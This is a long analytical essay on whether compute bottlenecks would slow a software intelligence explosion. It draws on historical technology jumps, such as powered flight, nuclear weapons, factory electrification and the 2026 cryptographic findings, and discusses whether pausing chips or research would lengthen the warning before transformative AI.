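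In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI that the economic studies typically compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs about twofold, while automated research might change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

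Davidson also argued against holding computing fixed, because research depends on experiments, and the same chips can run twice as many of them when algorithms become twice as efficient. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and those grow along with the models. Davidson replied that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the world can now run far fewer experiments of that size than ten years ago because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips.

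This is his best reply, but the scaling experiments weaken it. If much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, progress could have stayed fast even while a shortage of large experiments held back new ideas. Davidson's argument that researchers could find a way round the shortage is harder to test. They might learn to predict large models from small ones, stop failing experiments earlier, or work on tools that need no training. The shortage would be a bottleneck only if every such route failed.

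He concluded that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the ceiling would hardly matter until AI was supplying about 100,000 times as much research labour as people do. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, an increase that would take five years at the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year.

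### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies did. They collected figures on staff, pay, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies switch heavily towards chips when chips get cheaper relative to staff, then chips and staff are good substitutes.

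Their simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58, far too high for a ceiling to exist. Their other model assumes that research needs experiments near the size of the largest models, and that these experiments become more expensive as models grow. It gave an elasticity of about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore support almost opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment.

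The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If the split has changed much over the years, neither elasticity is reliable.

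Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on how well researchers and chips can substitute for each other inconclusive. A company could settle much of the question by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more chips, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less expensive version that uses AI systems in place of human researchers.

### How fast, and how likely

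In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assumed an elasticity of exactly 1 and simulated what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. They guessed that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assumed that software could improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits.

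They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The starting point matters as much as the speed, because three years of progress, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, would begin with systems that already match human researchers. Outsiders who expected another three years to prepare would have one. If the elasticity is below 1, these probabilities are too high, though continued growth in hardware would raise them again.

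*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks at the period before full automation and separates two ways in which better AI helps research. AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Neither can replace the other. If AI only gets cheaper to run, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

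Both returns have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the growing share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges are wide and include values below 1. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

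Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that efficiency improves more slowly when scale is held constant, and Tadepalli leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Both are reasons to think the 49% rate is too high if hardware stays fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already sustaining itself. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Raising a model by one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute, so for progress to sustain itself, each added point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain is about 9%, which is below the threshold but has been rising.

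The 9% is a rough calculation from company reports and surveys. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of roughly 4 times for its own staff. Companies clearly value this help, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. But chips that run AI coders can't run experiments at the same time, so this substitution leaves fewer chips for experiments.

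Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI is good at speeding up only one of them. Making that step free would halve the total cost, but progress would then stall until somebody improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as speeding up existing software, and less with new designs that take a large training run to test.

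### What Google DeepMind reported

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. According to the news site Decrypt, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

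This is what one would expect if people or experiments were still the bottleneck after code had become plentiful.

At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different when he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps Google's researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find bugs, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

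Both statements could be true. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so the help may have become more important since. AI may also have shortened the time between releases without making capability grow faster over the year. The October finding is based on measurements, though Google made them itself. Kavukcuoglu, who has an interest in making the company's progress sound impressive, was speaking generally in an interview.

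AI can also be a major factor in progress without making it accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* proposes testing for acceleration by dividing the boost each improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements build on one another only if this ratio is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, extra chips or staff speed up progress without changing the ratio, so a quick series of releases is weak evidence of its value. A ratio slightly above 1 would also be hard to notice at first, because the acceleration would start slowly. Google's steady index in October therefore rules out a strong feedback loop up to that point, but not a weak one that had just begun.

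If companies learn enough from each other's improvements, the ratio could be below 1 at every company but above 1 for the industry as a whole. A company could then correctly report that its AI was not driving an acceleration within the company, even though it was contributing to one across the industry.

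## What past technologies show about late ingredients and sudden jumps

Many older technologies also needed several ingredients, and historians often know which one came last and what happened next. These cases give a rough idea of how often progress jumps and who foresees the jumps.

### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) collected inventions that seemed to have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin. It chose a measure for each, gathered historical data, and compared every new record with the value predicted by the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. An invention that takes it to 800 adds 200, or 100 years of progress, in 5 years, which AI Impacts would count as a 95-year discontinuity.

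The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if no plausible continuation of the earlier trend would have reached the new level. They examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them. Ten events caused all of these jumps, and another 53 caused smaller or less clear ones. The ten include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the intercontinental missile and a new kind of superconductor. Because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, they regard their results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in technology generally.

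The base rate of sudden jumps for AI depends on whether one counts by time or by progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, but that such jumps made up about 14% of all progress. The yearly rate implies about a 1% chance over ten years, but it is so low partly because some trends include many centuries in which little happened. If AI goes through as much progress in those ten years as the other technologies did in their recorded histories, the chance would be closer to a third, the share of trends that had such a jump.

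The 100-year threshold also makes the count less reassuring than it looks, because a technology that is already advancing fast can improve enormously within months without reaching it. AI Impacts requires ten years of progress even for a moderate jump, which is a 59,000-fold increase on a measure that triples every year. The 81-fold overhang in the algorithm-last world would fall short of that, and so did AlexNet's advance in image recognition.

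The count also leaves out measures that start from zero. As AI Impacts points out, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of those scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on that measure. The invention of the aeroplane likewise isn't a jump in airspeed, because the airspeed records begin with it in 1903. AI Impacts doubts that this hides many important jumps, because a new ability that matters should also cause a jump in something broader that people were already measuring, such as the profit they can make from given resources. The aeroplane did cause such a jump, but only 16 years after its invention.

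### Powered flight

By 1900, people trying to build an aeroplane knew that it needed wings with enough lift, an engine light enough to carry, and a way to balance and steer. In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that balance and steering were the main remaining problem, and that all the others would be minor once somebody solved it.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, concentrated more on power. His unmanned steam-driven models flew more than half a mile in 1896, and the War Department gave him $50,000 to build a full-size aircraft. Its petrol engine produced about 52 horsepower, more than four times as much as the Wrights'. The aircraft crashed into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December.

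Wilbur and Orville Wright practised with gliders before they built a powered aircraft. In October 1902 they linked a movable rudder to wings that they could twist, which let them control the glider properly. Their mechanic then built an engine in about six weeks, and on 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Although they added the engine last, control was the last problem that nobody had known how to solve. If someone had solved it in 1870, when engines were far heavier, a light enough engine would have been the last missing ingredient.

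An expert who saw the 1902 glider had about 14 months' warning of powered flight. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched the Wrights fly, described their work to an audience in Paris in April 1903. But few people could tell how close the Wrights were. Wilbur himself later recalled saying in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. In October 1903 a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. Many European aviators had no warning, because they did not believe the Wrights until Wilbur flew in France in August 1908, more than four years after the first powered flight.

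The jump in AI Impacts' data came in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI Impacts puts this at 351 years of progress in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly more than 1,600 miles. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' aircraft had had enough range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners.

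Someone who tracked the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted this jump. Grace makes the same argument about the intercontinental missile. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Forecasters could therefore have predicted that the record would jump as soon as a rocket had the range. AI that has to finish a long job without help could cross a threshold in the same way.

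### Nuclear weapons

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear reaction could sustain itself if each reaction released enough neutrons to start another, but he knew of no element that would work. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons could split uranium, and in 1939 several groups showed that splitting it released spare neutrons. Engineers still needed a bomb design and enough fissile material, the kinds of uranium or plutonium that can sustain a fast chain reaction.

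Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, but producing the material for the bombs took until the summer of 1945. The factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's spending. Material was clearly the last ingredient for the uranium bomb, because the engineers trusted its simple design enough to use it without a full test. The plutonium bomb, which they tested on 16 July 1945, also needed a difficult new method of detonation.

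Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace suggests several reasons for such a large jump. Physicists had found a new source of energy, and by the time they understood that it could be used in weapons, it was already worth a huge effort. The government then spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A bomb also needs a critical mass, and less than that produces no nuclear explosion at all, so a stock of uranium can grow steadily for two years without producing a usable weapon.

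Nuclear weapons therefore show that a physical bottleneck doesn't always make arrival gradual. But copies were scarce at first, as expected when hardware is the last ingredient. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 because each one needed more of the same fissile material.

For nuclear physicists, the warning began in January 1939, about six and a half years before the test, but they disagreed about what it meant. Niels Bohr accepted that a bomb was possible in principle, but thought separating enough uranium would require turning the whole country into a factory. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The true amount was much larger, but their estimate persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously.

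The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and included whole new towns, but its size did not make it visible to everyone who wanted to know about it. Leading German physicists, by then prisoners in England, at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission, and correctly concluded that their work had become secret. A government that watches only for announcements could miss a halt in publication, and one that notices it could mistake a loss of scientific interest for secrecy.

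### Factory electrification

Electric power spread through American factories much more slowly. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882. By 1894 a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ran entirely on electric motors. But in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920.

Older factories had one large steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved relatively little. Factories gained much more by giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But to get these benefits, owners often had to rebuild a factory that was still profitable.

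Reorganisation was probably the last ingredient, but it was not the only cause of the delay. Electricity was expensive at first, and utilities sold it cheaply to large numbers of factories only after building bigger power stations. An owner who held off until 1915 may have been waiting partly for cheaper power and partly for an old building to wear out. These reasons are hard to separate because cheaper power also made rebuilding more attractive.

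Productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year in the two decades before 1919 and by about 5% a year in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors. At 5% a year, productivity rises 63% in a decade, an increase that would take almost fifty years at 1%. No single advance caused the faster growth, and the economy changed gradually over the decade.

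New technologies may produce a faster trend of this kind more often than an isolated jump. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is also a warning that more fast progress is likely to follow.

Experts could see electrification coming about thirty years before it transformed factories. It mostly surprised people who had expected the benefits sooner. This history supports Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of AI to electricity only to the extent that AI also depends on owners rebuilding their organisations.

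### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no earlier contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. RSA, one common method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography, another method, relies on a different mathematical problem. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly if someone built one that was large and reliable enough.

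For thirty years, breaking standard public-key cryptography looked like a hardware-last problem, because attackers had the algorithm but lacked a quantum computer capable of running it. Planners could watch quantum computers improve and estimate how much time they had left. *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (Alspach, 2026) describes the long-held assumption that quantum computers would be what finally broke this cryptography.

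On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had been testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said that the findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematical principles.

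The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. But the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US systems to immediately speed up their move to the new standards.

Outsiders have tried to work out which methods are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that the problem probably affects 256-bit elliptic curves and that RSA might still be acceptable for a while. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed either view.

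Even a confirmed weakness might not let anyone read a message. Cryptographers often call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still impractical. Common methods aim to make an attacker perform about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose a mathematical discovery cuts that to 2¹⁰⁰, or 270 million times fewer. If each step took one operation, a cluster like the AI training cluster in the earlier example, which performs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, would still need more than 300 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need about three hours. Nobody outside a small group knows where the new attacks fall in this range, so it is too early to call them a sudden jump in what attackers can do.

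For this problem, at least part of the missing ingredient turned out to be an idea, and counting the components of quantum computers would have given no warning of it. A different public sign had appeared four months earlier, on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected systems in use. The results showed that AI could do original work in cryptography, but not which method would fail next or when.

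Some specialists were still surprised in December. Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, told Newsweek that such warnings from the NSA were rare and that he had not expected this one (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The security expert Bruce Schneier was surprised because, as he notes in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the replacement algorithms are all relatively new, which makes a hurried move to them less obviously safe.

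### What the quantum preparations were worth

The most valuable preparation was probably developing replacement cryptography. The US standards agency NIST began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024. If it had waited for the December findings, engineers would now have to choose and test new methods in a hurry. Because the standards already existed, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could immediately back a faster move to them in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

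The timetables were less useful. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now, but have brought that forward to the first half of 2027. Soghoian writes that the industry thought it had much more time. He warns that a rushed change will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows what an earlier attack does to such plans. An organisation is in trouble if

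x + y > z

where x is the number of years its information must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to switch, and z is the number of years until attackers can break the old method. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later, so the organisation needs time for both. Suppose a hospital must protect its records for ten years and needs five years to switch. If a quantum computer arrives in 15 years, a hospital that starts today is just in time. If a mathematical attack becomes practical in four years, attackers could read messages recorded today while the hospital still had to keep them secret for another six.

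Organisations that had already switched to post-quantum key exchange are much better off, because it protects their new messages from this kind of recording. Many had put off replacing digital signatures, which made some sense. A signature proves who sent something, and an attacker who can't forge one until 2035 cannot use it to log in to a system in 2026. Valsorda now thinks organisations need to replace signatures immediately too.

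Partly by luck, the preparations also worked against a threat that few planners had in mind, because the same remedy covered both that threat and the one they expected. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind the new standards. *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) describes it as a theoretical quantum attack on the two main post-quantum methods. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. A later result could be more serious, and organisations would then have to switch again.

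Being able to replace one algorithm with another quickly is therefore useful whichever method fails. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness. It also helps that AI became good at finding weaknesses while engineers were still choosing new methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could be no better time for this, as long as AI did not undermine all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on (quoted in Willison, 2026).

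### The cases side by side

| Case | Ingredients | Last to arrive | First sign an expert could read | Arrival | Who was surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Wings, light engine, control | Control | Glider with good control, October 1902 | December 1903 | Most of the public, and many European aviators until 1908 |
| Nuclear weapons | Chain reaction, fissile material, bomb design | Fissile material | Discovery of fission, January 1939 | July 1945 | The public and leading German physicists |
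| Factory electrification | Motors, cheap power, reorganised factories | Reorganised factories | Fully electric mill, 1894 | 1920s | People who expected faster gains |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Computing power, a mathematical attack | A mathematical attack, though its practical use is unknown | AI results on HAWK and AES, July 2026 | Announced December 2026, with no known practical attack | Some cryptographers, and organisations waiting for quantum computers |

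Counting from the signs in the table, experts had about 14 months of warning for flight, six and a half years for nuclear weapons, thirty years for electrification and four months for the cryptographic announcement. These intervals depend heavily on the choice of sign. For nuclear weapons, the warning was 12 years if counted from Szilard's idea in 1933, but less than three if counted from Fermi's chain reaction, which only people with access to the secret project knew about.

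The size of a jump also depends on what is measured and which past trend it is compared with. AI Impacts finds that the power of explosives by weight jumped by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it finds no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Another of its ten large jumps is the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The ship was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Grace notes that naval ships had been growing on an even steeper curve. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

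Jumps are also easier to find in measures that matter less. AI Impacts found 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 per trend for all other measures. But some narrow measures matter a great deal. For example, a bomb's explosive power per unit of weight determines whether one aircraft can destroy a city, whatever the bomb costs.

### Recognising precursors in advance

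In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether weaker systems would provide a warning before very powerful AI. Christiano expected slightly worse AI to have large effects first. Yudkowsky replied that people can always find precursors afterwards, but that a precursor with nearly all the technology may have almost none of the impact. For instance, the Wrights built prototypes before their aeroplane, but these were not slightly slower aeroplanes. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed an hour before the first one that could.

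The pile is also a good example of what careful measurement can add. If each neutron in a pile produces k neutrons in the next generation, a neutron from outside eventually leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.9 the total is 10, at 0.99 it is 100, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. When k reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself. None of the earlier piles could have powered anything, so someone tracking only useful power would have seen no progress. But Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and knew roughly how many layers they would need.

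This weakens Yudkowsky's argument for people who have a good theory and access to the experiment, but the argument remains strong for everyone else. Fermi knew in advance that k had to reach 1, whereas nobody knows what score on which test would mean that an AI was about to become transformative.

The history of flight also shows that public evidence is of limited use to a government that has the wrong theory of what is missing. Anyone who measured progress by engine power would have expected Langley to fly first, and his successful models looked like excellent precursors. The Wrights' glider was a better sign, but only someone who already believed that control was the hard part would have seen its importance.

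People can also discover precursors after the event. Two days after the NSA's warning, Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, pointed out that the agency's 2015 list of approved methods had left out 256-bit elliptic curves. Wang suspects that the NSA already knew of the weakness. If so, the list was an eleven-year warning. But the agency was also announcing plans for quantum-resistant methods in 2015, and it may have wanted a larger margin of safety. People who studied the list closely at the time could not tell which explanation was right, and they still can't.

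The usefulness of a warning sign depends partly on how often it appears without anything following. Suppose ten striking AI results in cryptography appear over several years and only one comes shortly before a serious attack on systems in use. In hindsight that result will look like a clear precursor, but anyone who responded to all ten would have responded to nine false alarms. That might still be worthwhile if the response takes little effort, such as checking how quickly an organisation could change its algorithms.

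### How much four cases can support

All four technologies are famous, and in each case somebody found the missing ingredient. The sample excludes technologies that still lack one, such as fusion power, which has had encouraging experiments since the 1950s but no commercial power station. A historian who studies only successes will find that promising signs usually led to a working technology, and will overestimate how well such signs predict when one will arrive.

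The cases also differ on the questions that matter most for AI. In flight, a late idea left fairly little warning, but in explosives, a late physical ingredient still produced an enormous jump. Reorganising factories took decades. The cryptographic findings are too recent and too secret to show how a late idea changes attackers' abilities.

Even if all four technologies had shown the same pattern, the evidence would have been weak. Four randomly picked technologies that all showed the same pattern would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a pattern that holds only 47% of the time, and these four were not picked at random. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something always happens, and nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the claim that physical bottlenecks always lead to gradual change. But the four cases aren't enough to estimate a probability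 for AI. Researchers would need a much larger sample, including failures, and would have to record what experts thought the missing ingredient was before anyone knew the outcome.

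## Whether delaying one ingredient lengthens the warning

A government that can't tell which ingredient will arrive last might try to gain time by delaying one of them, for example by restricting chip production, banning large training runs or limiting research. Supporters expect such measures to give officials and safety researchers longer to prepare. Critics expect the other ingredients to accumulate in the meantime, so that AI improves much faster once the restriction ends.

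### What a delay does to the date and the jump

In the algorithm-last world, hardware is sufficient in 2036, but the algorithm doesn't arrive until 2040. The stock of chips triples every year, so the overhang is 81-fold by then. The table shows the effect of delaying or speeding up one ingredient while everything else continues as before.

| Change | Arrival | Hardware overhang at arrival |
|---|---|---|
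| None | 2040 | 81 |
| Chip stock stops growing for three years | 2040 | 3 |
| Chip stock stops growing for five years | 2041 | 1 |
| Algorithm three years later | 2043 | 2,187 |
| Both three years later | 2043 | 81 |
| Algorithm three years sooner | 2037 | 3 |

Halting chip production for three years doesn't change the arrival date, because the algorithm is still the last ingredient to arrive, but it removes most of the overhang. Delaying the algorithm postpones arrival and increases the overhang to 2,187, because the factories keep making chips. Delaying both by three years postpones arrival without making the jump larger.

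A delay adds warning only if it falls between the sign and the arrival. A limit on research adds no warning if it delays the first small test of the algorithm by as much as the launch. The five-year halt in chips postpones arrival by only one year, but the algorithm already exists throughout that year, when nobody has enough chips to use it fully, so anyone who knows about the test gets an extra year to prepare.

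The same policies work differently in the hardware-last world, where researchers have the algorithm in 2036 and enough chips in 2040. Slowing research enough to delay the algorithm by three years, to 2039, would leave arrival in 2040 but cut the warning from four years to one. A three-year halt on chips would delay arrival to 2043 and lengthen the warning to seven years. Based on these examples, a government that had to slow one ingredient without knowing which was last should choose hardware. The examples keep the amount of hardware needed fixed, though, and better algorithms would reduce it.

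### Slowing hardware or hurrying software

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg suggested that if AI seemed stuck for lack of software, the world might need institutions that could contain a late breakthrough and limit an arms race. These institutions might even slow Moore's law, the long trend of the number of components on a chip doubling about every two years. He doubted that anyone would manage this. Few people would see the breakthrough coming, so few would pay for decades of precautions, and chip buyers did not want slower progress.

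Sandberg also considered the opposite policy of finding the software early, while hardware is still scarce. In the table, getting the algorithm three years sooner cuts the overhang from 81 to 3, but AI also arrives earlier. He thought this was probably very hard, since any easy obstacle would already have been removed. He had slightly more hope for work on brain emulation, which might give AI researchers the missing insights while they were still short of hardware.

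This argument does not justify spending more on AI. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* compares several kinds of overhang and how quickly developers would use them up. It concludes that takeoff can be softer in a world where AI comes early, but that bringing AI forward through more investment would probably make takeoff faster. One likely reason is that investors can't pay for the missing algorithm alone. Their money also buys chips, data and staff that are available when takeoff begins.

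In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judges faster hardware progress to be bad on balance, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*. It would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. The larger hardware overhang would leave less time to respond during the transition and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Cheap hardware would also help small projects, which he thought were less likely to be careful. The one possible benefit he saw was that a faster transition might leave a single authority in charge instead of several competing ones.

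Faster hardware had also given people the internet, which helped them organise work on AI risk. Bostrom suggested that existing computers were probably good enough for that. The post reports that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, pointing out that people in the 1960s could have said the same about their computers. The uses that a chip limit would prevent are hard to count because nobody has invented them yet.

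### Whether paused technologies catch up

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry about pauses with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities that is completely lifted at the end. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can train much larger systems as soon as it ends.

Suppose AI gains one level of ability a year, is at level 5 at the start of 2031, and becomes transformative at level 10. Without a ban, transformative AI arrives at the start of 2036, after people have lived with levels 5 to 9 for five years. With a ban from 2031 to 2036 and a full return to the old trend within a year afterward, AI passes level 10 before the end of 2036. The five-year ban then delays transformative AI by less than a year, and people see levels 6 to 9 for only a few months. If progress instead resumes at one level a year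 with no catch-up, transformative AI arrives in 2041, and people still get five years with the weaker systems.

AI Impacts notes that if catch-up growth were certain, it might be better not to pause, and to hope that a shortage of computing keeps progress smooth. To find out how likely catch-up growth is, AI Impacts looked at other technologies with one very important input, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures. It found no case in which a technology leapt forward after a period when that input kept improving and the technology did not.

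That is useful evidence against assuming a leap is automatic, but AI chips are an unusual input because their stock can grow so quickly. If engines improve by 5% a year, a five-year pause in car-making leaves engineers with engines that are 28% better. A stock of AI chips that triples every year grows 243-fold in the same time. A search of technologies built from inputs like engines and girders could not have found a comparable case.

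The 243-fold figure is based on companies continuing to buy chips at the present rate, which is doubtful if they can't train anything new. If they only replaced old chips and spent no more than before, their computing power would grow less than fourfold in five years, at Barnett's rate of about 1.3-fold a year for improvements in computing per dollar. The size of the overhang therefore depends mostly on how a pause affects spending. A complete ban on new models might reduce spending a lot, but a ban on training alone might not, because customers already want more of today's AI than the chips can supply.

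### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's six weeks

The dispute became practical in September 2026, when Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly an employee's access. It would also put a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pace frontier development more generally. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

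Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude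 model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, but the staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

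Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. In that model, the same delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits.

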